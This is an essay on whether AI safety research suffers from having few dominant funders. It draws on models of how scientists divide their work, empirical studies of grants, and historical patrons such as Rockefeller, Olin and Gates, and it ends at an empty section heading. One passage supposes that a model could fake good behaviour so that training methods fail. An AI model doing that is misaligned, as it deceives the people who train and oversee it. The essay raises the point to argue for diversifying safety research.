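Researchers might also split between A and B for selfish reasons. Suppose each member of a successful group has an equal chance of winning a prize. As A gets crowded, each person's chance of the prize falls, and some will move to B. In this example they would settle at seven on A and three on B, which is almost as good as the best split. But the people who move need salaries, and if the only funder supports nothing but A, they won't get paid to work on B.

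### When splitting stops helping

The benefit of the split depends heavily on how the two approaches' chances of working are related. The table treats them as independent. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both work, in which case the six-four split would raise the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.97. If instead B were workable only when A was too, the split would lower the chance slightly, from 0.70 to 0.69.

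In AI safety, a second approach is a poor hedge if it would fail for the same reason as the first. Two ways of training a model to behave well might both fail if the model can fake good behaviour. If one of them is already funded, a long shot that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour could be worth more than the other. OpenAI gave a similar reason for supporting foundational work that doesn't share the leading methods' assumptions.

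The example also assumes that the first few people on an approach achieve the most. Kitcher considered a case in which an approach makes little progress until enough people have joined. On his curve for this case, if an approach needs all ten people to reach its full prospects, the six-four split gives 0.51, against 0.70 for putting everyone on A. Even a funder who had to guess which approach was better would do best to put everyone on one. Experiments that need a lot of computing power may fit this case, whereas a mathematician can often start alone.

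A neglected approach that needs many people is also hard to start, because the first person to switch to it achieves almost nothing. Kitcher thought that laboratory directors could help by taking a whole group with them. A large grant can also help by letting a new organisation hire many people at once, as Coefficient's $160m for Resolution does. This would be difficult with a series of small grants.

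Kitcher also assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer. This assumption is less likely to hold in alignment research, because a method might work on today's models and fail on more capable ones. If nobody could tell which of two apparent successes was real, having both would help much less.

### When researchers agree too soon

Researchers divided among approaches may not stay divided for long. Zollman (2007) simulated how sharing results affects a scientific community and concluded that scientists can sometimes be more reliable as a group when they know less about each other's experiments.

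In one model, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old drug's success rate, but not whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug they currently favour, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it, so if a run of bad luck convinces everyone that it is worse, they all stop prescribing it and never discover their mistake.

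Zollman compared two kinds of small group: fully connected groups, in which everyone sees all the results, and rings, in which each person sees only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong. In a ring, a misleading batch of results discourages only a few people, and the others may keep testing the better drug long enough to correct the error. Philosophers call this temporary disagreement *transient diversity*.

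Something similar may have happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, but he used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. On the usual account, most researchers then ignored the possibility of infection for over twenty years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria are the main cause of ulcers.

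Zollman's result holds only in fairly special conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) ran at least 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings in their paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* With ten researchers, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from limited communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds, while the ring always reached it but took 1,977 rounds.

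Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data and almost no difference between the options. These conditions fit some small AI safety agendas fairly well, since a handful of people produce few results and nobody can yet show which approach is better. They fit less well where many teams can run the same experiment on an AI system. Rosenstock and colleagues caution that the match between these models and real communities is "loose at best".

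They also think there are better remedies than hiding data. Some researchers could stubbornly keep testing an unpopular theory, or the community could demand more evidence before it gives up on one. Transient diversity was useful in all the models they discuss, even those in which sparse communication didn't help. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* likewise argues that many methods of improving teamwork help because they keep several solutions under consideration while a group decides.

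A funder could therefore pay a few people to continue with an unpopular approach for a fixed period and let everyone share their results. A funder could also cause the problem Zollman described, even when the data aren't misleading by chance. If the main funder stops paying for an approach, researchers stop producing evidence about it, though they may still believe in it.

### Choosing projects by merit or by lottery

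In most of these models, scientists choose what to work on, although in practice they can do only what someone will pay for. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a central funder. Avin worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but the model is about science in general.

The model represents a field as a square grid. Each point is a possible project, neighbouring points are similar projects, and the height of a point is the value of its results. Grants last between two and seven years. When a grant ends, the scientist moves to the best project nearby and applies again, competing with newcomers who start at random points. About one application in five succeeds. Repeating a finished project is worth nothing. In the fuller version, a major discovery also reduces the value of similar projects and creates a new hill elsewhere on the grid.

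Avin ran each simulation for 50 years under five funding rules. This table gives the results for large grids in the fuller version.

| Rule | Whom the funder picks | Total value of results |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | The most valuable projects, however unfamiliar | High |
| Peer review | The most valuable projects among those similar to earlier work | Lower |
| Lottery | Applicants at random | About as high as with perfect knowledge |
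| Same scientists | The people who already have grants | Low |
| Half and half | Half by peer review, half by lottery among unfamiliar projects | About as high as with perfect knowledge |

Peer review did badly because reviewers could judge only projects within two steps of something already tried. Avin based this limit partly on a study in which reviewers' scores dropped sharply for very novel proposals. The lottery still did better when reviewers could see three steps, and the half-and-half rule did better than pure peer review even at four or five.

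The size of the field also affects how well selection based on past results works. In *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, an earlier version of the work, this method did slightly better than a lottery on small grids and much worse on large ones. AI safety probably counts as large if it includes everything from complexity theory to export controls, but a single call for proposals about benchmarks might not.

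Some of Avin's assumptions favour the lottery. In the model, all scientists are equally skilled and finish every project, and no project does harm. A real lottery would sometimes fund people who can't do the work. Newcomers in the model also start at random points, so picking them at random spreads the research out. In AI safety, many applicants propose what they expect funders to like, and a lottery among similar proposals would produce similar projects. A lottery might add variety only after applicants believed that unusual ideas had a chance.

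The funder in Avin's model also waits for applications, while Coefficient increasingly designs projects and recruits people to run them. That could help it fund approaches far from existing work, if its staff think of them. Avin warns against basing policy directly on one idealised model, and trials of real grant lotteries would be better evidence.

### How a funder can shift a field without changing anyone's mind

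A funder that selects for a particular method can also change what a field believes. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts with drugs that doctors prescribed in the 1980s to suppress irregular heartbeats. The cardiologist Bernard Lown had urged caution, and his group tested whether patients taking such drugs lived longer, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle tested whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks.

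Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a lot and gained influence, and his way of measuring success became standard. In 1989, a large trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had caused tens of thousands of deaths, possibly hundreds of thousands.

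Morganroth had held his views before he took the companies' money. The companies had no need to corrupt him, because they could choose him.

In Holman and Bruner's simulation, 20 honest researchers compare two treatments. One works 50% of the time and the other 45%, but the researchers use different methods, and some methods overstate how well the worse treatment works. A company pays for extra experiments by anyone whose method overstates its product's success by more than a certain amount. Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer learns the method of an existing researcher, most often a productive one. The researchers the company funds therefore produce more of the evidence and train more of the newcomers.

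In the model, even small amounts of company money made the group much less likely to settle on the better treatment, though no researcher changed methods or distorted results. When all the researchers used the same method, the money had no effect because the company could not select among them by method.

Adding an independent funder could make things worse. If it supported the most productive researchers, it often picked people who were productive because the company had paid for their experiments. The independent funder helped when it ignored company-funded work and judged researchers on the rest.

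If the new donors from AI companies give to the groups with the longest publication lists, they may be repeating Coefficient's earlier choices, because Coefficient's money paid for many of those publications. They could instead judge each group by what it achieved with the money it had, or set aside some funding for people who haven't had large grants.

The comparison with drug companies is limited, since Good Ventures isn't selling a treatment and a funder might prefer a method because it is better. But a sincere preference for a misleading method can have the same effect as a commercial motive. The heart drugs are a worrying precedent for AI safety, where researchers can test a model's behaviour in weeks but may wait years to learn whether a safety method works on much more capable systems.

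Diversity makes a field easier to manipulate in Holman and Bruner's model, but makes success more likely in Kitcher's. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that drug regulation limits companies' influence by limiting diversity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) would rather keep diversity and allocate research money at random. In Holman and Bruner's model, the danger comes from different ways of measuring success, so AI safety researchers may be able to avoid some of this trade-off by pursuing different approaches while agreeing in advance on how to test them.

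### How many approaches to keep

Grantmakers can't use any of these models to determine how many approaches to fund, because the answer depends on numbers that nobody has. In the example with ten researchers, it would be worth assigning one of them to a third approach if that approach had more than about a 5% chance of being workable. But if each researcher had only a one in ten chance, instead of one in two, of making a workable approach succeed, the overall chance of success would be 0.46 with all ten on A and 0.40 with the six-four split. Assigning anyone to even a second approach would then lower the chance of success.

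With 100 of these slower researchers, a 60–40 split would again be better (0.79 compared with 0.70). So the case for supporting less popular approaches should get stronger as the field grows, unless those approaches all need large teams.

Real data could narrow the range a little. *A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities* (2019) combines a landscape like Avin's with publication records and studies of peer review. A similar model of AI safety could use Trace and Arb's list of agendas. The records would show which agendas grew after receiving funding, but not whether those that were never funded would have worked.

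The models also mostly assume that everyone agrees on what success is. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity* points out that scientists may judge the same work by different but legitimate standards. Given the same results, a sociotechnical researcher and someone who studies neural networks might disagree about whether a technique had made AI safer, and no division of researchers between approaches would settle that disagreement.

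It is also unclear whether real funders behave like the modelled ones. Coefficient's 2025 call covered 21 research areas, so it doesn't fund only one approach, but it may have funded each area because its staff thought well of it, not to support work they doubted. SFF's process leaves more room for work that most of its recommenders doubt. An outsider could compare the two funders by asking their grantmakers to rank research agendas in private and then checking how much money went to the ones they ranked low.

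## What studies of science funding show

Economists have tested some of these ideas on real grants, mostly in medicine and biology, where public databases record who got money, what they published and how often others cited it. Hardly any of this research compares fields with few funders to fields with many. Most of it looks instead at how a funder divides its money among scientists.

### Few funders or few recipients

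The HHI can measure concentration among funders or among the people they fund. If one foundation gives equal grants to 1,000 scientists, the HHI is 10,000 for funders and 10 for recipients. If ten foundations of equal size each divide their money equally among the same five laboratories, the HHI is 1,000 for funders and 2,000 for recipients. A scientist with an unusual idea might well prefer the field with one foundation, because its money reaches many more recipients.

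AI safety funding is also somewhat concentrated among recipients. Coefficient promised at least $230m in 2026 to two organisations, Resolution and Redwood Research. That is between 23% and 44% of its total for the year, depending on whether the total is nearer $1bn or $527m.

Adding funders can make concentration among recipients worse. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen warn in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2019) that this is likely when funders use similar criteria and don't keep track of whom the others have funded, because they all pick the same strong applicants. Denmark may be an example. Madsen and Aagaard found in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (2020) that the money went disproportionately to a small elite and a narrow set of topics, despite the Danish system's reputation for equality. They think the likely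 causes include overlapping priorities and a lack of coordination among public and private funders.

The same could happen in AI safety. New donors with similar tastes would give more security to groups like FAR.AI, which already has several large funders, but wouldn't help a group that all the existing funders had turned down.

### Whether larger grants pay

Aagaard and his co-authors screened 3,567 articles and reviewed the 92 that dealt with the concentration of funding among individual scientists and research groups. Nineteen of these compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of the 19, larger grants made no difference, were associated with worse results, or brought diminishing gains above some threshold. The other two found that larger grants were associated with better results, but didn't test whether the gains diminished.

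The grant size above which gains began to shrink varied widely. At one branch of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, laboratories gained little from funding above about $300,000, and those with more than $750,000 published less. At another branch, the gains from a larger grant began to shrink only above about $4.5m. In an extreme case, South Africa's research chairs, each extra paper from a chairholder cost 22 times as much as one from a comparable scientist without a chair.

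When returns to funding diminish, a funder that can tell which scientists are better should spread its money, but quite unequally. Suppose a scientist's output grows with the square root of their funding, and one of two scientists produces twice as much as the other with any given sum. If the weaker scientist would produce one unit with $1m, giving the whole $1m to the stronger scientist produces 2.00 units, and splitting it equally produces 2.12. The best division is $800,000 to the stronger scientist and $200,000 to the weaker, which produces 2.24.

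The review has some weaknesses. Of the 92 papers, 28 are opinion pieces, editorials or blog posts, and many of the empirical ones report simple correlations. Nearly half of the 92 cover medicine. The reviewers described the results as "not clear-cut" in Research Professional News.

In a larger and more recent study, *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) examined 182,810 Japanese grants in the life sciences and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013. To find out which grants led to new topics, they counted how often each grant holder's papers carried "emerging keywords", meaning subject terms in the top 5% for growth in a given year.

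Scientists with larger grants each produced more emerging keywords, but the total number of keywords rose in proportion to spending only for grants of up to 5m yen, or about $45,000 at 110 yen to the dollar. (The paper's abstract gives the limit as 5m yen a year, but the analysis sorts grants by their total size.) The researchers concluded that Japan would get more new topics from many small grants than from a few large ones.

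Ohniwa and his co-authors' method probably exaggerates the advantage of small grants, because it counts everything a grant holder published in the following six years, whoever paid for it. Suppose a scientist would produce ten emerging keywords with no grant, one more with a grant of 1m yen, and 20 more with a grant of 10m yen. The small grant then appears to yield 11 keywords per million yen and the large one three, although the large grant added twice as many per million. The researchers did compare output before and after each grant, but they calculated value for money from the total afterwards.

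The Japanese grants also didn't pay the lead scientist's salary. A university professor can do a lot of research with $45,000, whereas an independent AI safety researcher may have to live on it. BlueDot's grants are even smaller and are probably most useful to people who already have an income.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and urged him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. The NIH gave him the grant, and he spent nearly all his effort on the third project anyway. It worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. Capecchi later wrote that if he hadn't got good data in time, his NIH funding would have come to "an abrupt end".

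*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examines whether scientists explore more when their funder tolerates failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appoints scientists for about five years and usually renews them at least once. It lets them change projects whenever they like and gives anyone it drops two more years of funding. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project.

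The study compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and still needed outside grants, especially from the NIH. After removing people who had no good match in the other group, the researchers had 69 Hughes scientists and 348 prizewinners. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Hughes scientists. These are their estimates of the effect of a Hughes appointment:

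| Type of paper | Change in number |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Among the most cited 5% | +55% |
| Among the most cited 1% | +96% |
| Less successful than anything the scientist published before the appointment | +35% |

The Hughes scientists had more failures (the last row), which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater risk-taking, but they also published more papers of every kind. The share of their papers that flopped hardly changed (1.35 divided by 1.39 is about 0.97), while the share in the top 1% rose by about 40%. These comparisons are rough because the estimates for flops and for total output come from different methods. The subjects of the papers are better evidence of exploration. The Hughes scientists used newer keywords, and a more varied set of journals cited their work.

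The Hughes scientists also moved slightly further from their old subjects than the prizewinners did. The overlap between the keywords on their earlier and later papers was about 10% lower. The researchers interviewed eight current and former Hughes scientists. Some had been eager to start on a new disease or organism, while others had waited until Hughes renewed their funding for the first time. Established scientists may therefore take years to change direction even when their funder encourages it.

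Hughes didn't ask anyone to take up a particular topic, so the 10% is a poor guide to how much a targeted call for proposals would change what researchers work on. To measure this in AI safety, someone could compare what grantees published before and after winning grants under Coefficient's 2025 call. Capecchi's case shows that the money may not go where the funder intended. A dominant funder probably has less influence over the direction of research when it gives general support than when it pays for agreed milestones.

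The Hughes scientists' success has other possible explanations. They had larger budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH money. Hughes may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new. The researchers tried to allow for this by matching the two groups on their earlier work, but they acknowledge that a selection committee might see promise that doesn't yet appear in a candidate's publications.

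This is still the most useful of the studies for judging whether a field needs more funders, because it shows what a second funder with different rules can do. Hughes spent almost $700m a year, about 2.5% of the NIH's $28.4bn budget at the time. When Hughes scientists applied to the NIH, its reviewers gave their proposals worse scores than the prizewinners' proposals, though people with Hughes money may have put less work into applying. Hughes apparently supported excellent work that the NIH would have been slower to fund.

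However, the two groups did about equally well for the first three years, and the Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. An AI safety donor who expects very powerful systems before then might reasonably prefer projects that produce results sooner.

### How reviewers treat new ideas

Long grants and unequal grants both work better if reviewers can recognise good science, including science unlike anything they have seen. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this by running a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers to review 150 short research proposals on hormone-related diseases. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 scores.

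To measure novelty, the team counted how many pairs of a proposal's subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, and only the most novel fifth did badly. A straight-line estimate puts the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel, but this is misleading because it leaves out the initial rise.

This result is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. The team could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, so they had to adjust for other differences between proposals, and they had the information to do this for only 689 of the scores. They also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really were worse bets on average. An earlier version of the work, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), put the penalty at 4.5 percentile points of rank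 for each standard deviation of novelty. That is about seven places in a field of 150, which would matter mainly to proposals near the cut-off.

The experiment's firmest finding is that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. The team had assigned reviewers at random, so closeness must have caused the difference. Boudreau and his co-authors suggest that experts in a proposal's area notice more of its flaws.

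The medical school result complicates Jason Green-Lowe's argument that AI safety grantmakers favour research over advocacy because they like work that resembles their own. In that study, familiarity with a subject made reviewers harsher. Both could be true, because all the proposals in the study were for research. A former researcher might prefer research to lobbying in general and still be hard on any proposal in their own speciality. If so, a funder that hires an expert in agent foundations to fill a gap may find that the expert rejects most of the applications. The funder might do better to compare each proposal with others that the same person has scored.

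Reviewers have some ability to predict which proposals will be productive. Among 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, those with better review scores led to more papers, patents and very highly cited work. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations, even after adjustment for the applicants' publication records, institutions and previous grants. The relationship was strongest among the best-scored proposals, which would be surprising if reviewers simply rewarded safe projects. However, the data cover only funded proposals, so they can't show how many brilliant ideas the NIH turned down.

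*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, a reanalysis of the same data, concludes that the scores explain only about 1% of the variation in what grants produce. It covers only proposals that scored in the top 20%, so reviewers may be better at telling good proposals from bad ones than at ranking the good ones.

The two findings are compatible. The average grant led to 291 citations, but the standard deviation was 574. A difference of 15% is therefore about 43 citations, or 0.075 standard deviations. Squaring that gives the share of the variation explained, 0.6%. Following the scores is worthwhile for a funder that makes thousands of grants, because small advantages add up, but it is much less help in choosing between two proposals. Coefficient makes a few hundred AI grants a year and is concentrating on larger ones, so it depends more on a few individual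 judgements, which even good reviewers often get wrong.

Adding reviewers won't remove a bias against unfamiliar ideas if they all share it. In a newer experiment, 354 evaluators judged 101 entries in a NASA contest for a robotic arm. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) argues from this experiment that varied expertise helps an organisation recognise innovations. But engineers can build a robotic arm and test it, so it may be easier to agree on a good one than on a good plan for aligning a superintelligence.

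### When a leading scientist dies

Newcomers may stay out of a field because they expect its leading figure to oppose them. If so, more of them should enter after that person dies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used an algorithm to identify subfields of articles closely related to each scientist's recent work, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died.

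After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and everyone else published more. A working-paper version of Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* puts the increase for non-collaborators at 8.6% on average. The new articles drew on different literature and were unusually likely to be highly cited. Their authors mostly came from other fields. The researchers were surprised that the dead scientist's rivals within the subfield did not take over.

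Outsiders apparently stayed away because they preferred not to challenge the leading scientists, which resembles a chilling effect. The scientists don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. After a leading scientist died, however, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. Entry also seemed weaker in tight-knit subfields.

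A dominant scientist is only partly like a dominant donor, because the NIH could still fund other researchers after a scientist died, whereas a donor who leaves takes the money too. The study is more relevant to AI safety's senior researchers and grantmakers, whose opinions might deter newcomers even if there were many donors. It also suggests that a single departure might not make the field much easier for newcomers to enter, because the field is tight-knit.

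Newcomers have changed AI safety without established researchers dying first. For example, Open Philanthropy's money helped researchers who preferred experiments gain influence. A new funder can have some of the same effect as the death of a leading scientist in biology, at least until the researchers it favours become the established figures.

Azoulay and his co-authors warn against applying their results to fields where scientists collaborate differently, such as pure mathematics, with its very small teams, and particle physics, with its very large ones. AI safety ranges from a theorist working alone to a $160m organisation.

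### Applying the results to AI safety

Two of the studies in Aagaard's review look at the number or variety of funders. Gök, Rigby and Shapira studied papers from six smaller European countries and found that those acknowledging a greater variety of funders had more citations, but those with more funding sources per author had fewer. Yan, Wu and Song found that the number of funding sources only weakly predicted citations. Both results are weak evidence about AI safety. The studies compare papers within fields, and a laboratory may have several funders because it is good.

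American biology's funding was more concentrated than AI safety's by the usual measure, the effective number of funders. In 2007 the NIH had $28.4bn, the National Science Foundation $6bn, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute about $700m and the American Cancer Society $147m. If those had been the only funders, the effective number would have been 1.5, compared with 1.8 for AI safety philanthropy in 2025. The calculation leaves out companies, universities and other charities, and much of the National Science Foundation's money goes to other sciences. Still, the case of biology shows that a field can flourish for decades while one body supplies most of its public money.

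The NIH, however, sends applications to around 200 committees of outside scientists, each covering its own subject, while Coefficient's AI grantmakers all work for one employer. The success of American biology is therefore better evidence that a field can rely on one source of money than that it can rely on one team's judgement.

A bigger obstacle is that nearly all of these studies measure success by counting papers and citations, which are imperfect signs of good medicine and worse signs of safer AI. If most AI safety researchers share an outlook, they will cite work that fits it, so a field with a serious blind spot could look very productive. Studies of AI safety grants would also need to measure other outcomes, such as whether a safety method still worked on later models or whether outside teams could reproduce the result.

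AI safety funders also make too few grants to show quickly whether reviewers' scores predict results. If reviewers' scores were as weakly related to results as they are among the NIH's better proposals, a study would need about 1,000 scored grants to have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship. The five funders that reported their numbers made about half that many grants in 2025, and not all funders score applications. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications and made hundreds of grants. If it kept the scores, a researcher could already test how well they predicted what the grantees went on to do.

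## What dominant private patrons did to other fields

Studies of grants usually follow scientists for a few years, but a patron can take decades to change a field, and historians have traced some of these longer effects. Their evidence is less tidy than a comparison of review scores, but it covers patrons who, like Coefficient Giving, chose what a young field would work on.

### Rockefeller and molecular biology

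Before the Second World War, private foundations were the most important patrons of academic science in the United States. Government and industry spent more on science, but they designed and did the research themselves, as Kohler explains in *The Management of Science*. In the 1920s the Rockefeller Foundation gave universities money for buildings and endowments and let them choose the research, because its trustees didn't want anyone to accuse them of "dictating the course of scientific research". But the universities grew so fast that by the middle of the decade the foundation could no longer influence all of academic science this way, and it had to concentrate on less of it to keep its influence. A large funder whose share of a field is falling may therefore become more selective.

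Warren Weaver, a mathematician by training, became head of the foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. He believed that biologists could make rapid progress with the methods of physics and chemistry. He drew up a plan, picked projects that fitted it and went looking for scientists to carry them out, which was new for the foundation. (He had been less perceptive about physics. Kohler reports that he had once thought quantum mechanics was a flash in the pan.)

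The programme ran from 1933 to 1951, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Among much else, it paid for Linus Pauling's work on chemical bonds and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on how genes govern metabolism. The historian Lily Kay estimated that the American part cost about $25m up to 1959. The foundation's share of the field's funding is hard to state, because the field wasn't called "molecular biology" until Weaver coined the term in 1938.

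*A Report on Scientific Branch Creation* describes how, from 1933, Weaver's division funded what it called "quantitative biology" at the expense of other sciences. Even in the mid-1940s, scientists who moved into the new field thought they were taking a gamble.

Historians disagree about how much the money mattered. *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, published by the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting" the field. Lily Kay's *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) also attributes the field's growth to deliberate steering, but by both leading scientists and their sponsors, who shared a vision of science and society. *Biopower* goes further and describes the programme as an attempt to use the life sciences for social control.

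Pnina Abir-Am has disputed the standard account since 1982. According to the summary of her view in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller* (García Deister, 2011), the Rockefeller Foundation sped up the spread of molecular methods through the life sciences but had no direct part in the emergence of molecular biology.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. If molecular biology means studying living things with the tools of physics and chemistry, Rockefeller paid for much of its early growth. But if it means working out how DNA stores and controls information, several of the decisive results came after Weaver's programme had ended. A patron who names a field can easily get credit for later work done under that name. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* takes a middle position, that Weaver and the foundation were vital in setting the stage.

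### Olin and law and economics

Law and economics is the study of legal rules in terms of their costs and incentives. Under one of its theories, people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. If a $100 fence would avert a 1% chance of a $20,000 injury, the expected harm is $200, so an owner who doesn't build it is careless.

Law and economics began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, with some help from a small conservative foundation. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*, the John M. Olin Foundation gave $100,000 in 1974 to a centre that the law professor Henry Manne ran in Miami, and had spent more than $68m on the field by the time it closed in 2005. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy, calls Olin by far the field's largest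 funder for several decades but gives no percentage. Its account of the field relies mainly on a book by the political scientist Steven Teles.

Teles credits Manne with much of the field's early success, because he persuaded donors to fund courses for law professors and judges, and fellowships for economists to attend law school. Gindis and Medema (2022) likewise argue that academic entrepreneurs drove the movement. In the 1980s Olin began funding programmes at elite law schools, expecting other schools to copy them, and many did.

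Money alone wasn't enough. The Urban Institute's summary of a literature review by David Austin Walsh, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, describes two of Manne's failures. At Rochester he had the administration's support but couldn't attract large donors, and at Emory he had Olin's backing but not the administration's.

The ideas may also have spread because they were useful. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, told Teles that he got tenure for pointing out that in bankruptcy a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. *A New Study Utterly Fails to Demonstrate the Sinister Effects*, a reply to Walsh in the libertarian magazine Reason, similarly questions whether the field's best scholars needed conservative money to become influential. It also criticizes Walsh for not comparing conservative giving with left-leaning giving. This is a fair criticism of most histories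 of philanthropy, which seldom include a similar field that had no patron.

It is harder to say what work lost out because of Olin's funding. Critical legal studies, a left-wing movement that held that law is a form of politics, lost influence as law and economics gained it. But *Neoliberalism and the Crisis of Legal Theory* (Blalock, 2014) describes contradictory explanations for the movement's decline, including that law schools absorbed its main ideas and that it failed to offer an alternative. Blalock's own explanation is the wider rise of market thinking. Olin may have contributed to that rise, but so did many other people and events.

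### The judges who took Manne's course

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) measured the effect of one of Manne's projects, a two-week economics course for federal judges that ran from 1976 to 1998. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. By 1990, forty per cent of federal judges had attended, including both Democratic and Republican appointees.

The course was usually full in its first decade, and Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. The researchers compared how each judge's decisions changed after the course with how decisions changed among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years.

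| Outcome | Change after the course | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal judges' opinions | +0.3 standard deviations | Fades in the long run |
| Appeal judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 to 17 percentage points | Votes were already shifting before the course in some versions |
| Appeal judges' conservative votes in economic cases | +5 to 30 points, depending on the method | Sample covers only 5% of cases |
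| Trial judges' use of prison | +6 points | Clear for only about two years |

The researchers estimate that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting by appeal judges between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply their lowest estimate of its effect, 5 points, by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. Their highest estimate would give 60% of the rise, so the figure of a tenth is very rough.

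Even so, this is unusually good evidence that a few donors can influence public decisions through education, and that the effects can be unpredictable. Judges became more likely to send people to prison, although the course put little emphasis on criminal law. The effect was smaller and uncertain for drug crimes, perhaps because Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, wanted to legalise drugs.

The study doesn't show that concentrated funding caused any of this. A course can teach one school of thought even when it has many donors. Manne told Teles that he once wrote to eleven large corporations asking for $10,000 each, and all of them paid within weeks.

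### Gates and malaria

By early 2008 the Gates Foundation had spent about $1.2bn on malaria research since 2000, or roughly $150m a year. The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) compares this with an average of $84m a year in the 1990s, apparently from all funders, so one new donor was spending almost twice as much as the whole field had a decade earlier.

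In February 2008, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO). Kochi called the Gates Foundation's money crucial, but warned that its dominance could stifle the diversity of scientists' views and leave the WHO without a policymaking role. According to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*, he wrote that the leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'". Each scientist's funding was linked to that of the others, so they had reason to protect one another's work, and the WHO struggled to find independent reviewers.

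Tadataka Yamada, who ran the Gates Foundation's global health programme, rejected the charge, saying that the foundation didn't hold scientists captive and that it encouraged outside review. But Kochi thought outside review had become difficult because so many of the qualified reviewers had Gates money.

One dispute was over giving infants malaria drugs at routine vaccinations, whether or not they were ill. Kochi thought the evidence was too weak and objected to pressure on the WHO to recommend the practice. The WHO recommended it for parts of Africa in 2010, which may be because the researchers with Gates money were right or because the pressure worked.

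Kochi also opposed the foundation's goal of eradicating malaria. He criticised the foundation for pressing scientists to follow its approach and thought the money would be better spent on mosquito nets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008). Regina Rabinovich, who ran the foundation's work on infectious diseases, said that Bill and Melinda Gates knew eradication would take a long time, more money and probably a vaccine.

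The Gates Foundation's goal of eradicating malaria changed what scientists looked for. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria* describes growing interest in a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease but would not protect the person who received it. Researchers also paid more attention to the relapsing form of malaria common in Asia and South America, which a campaign to save the most lives might have left for later.

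Research that didn't interest the foundation probably received a smaller share of the money than before, but not necessarily fewer dollars, because total funding had grown so much. The same is true of AI safety since 2015.

### Modest grants in behavioural economics and bioethics

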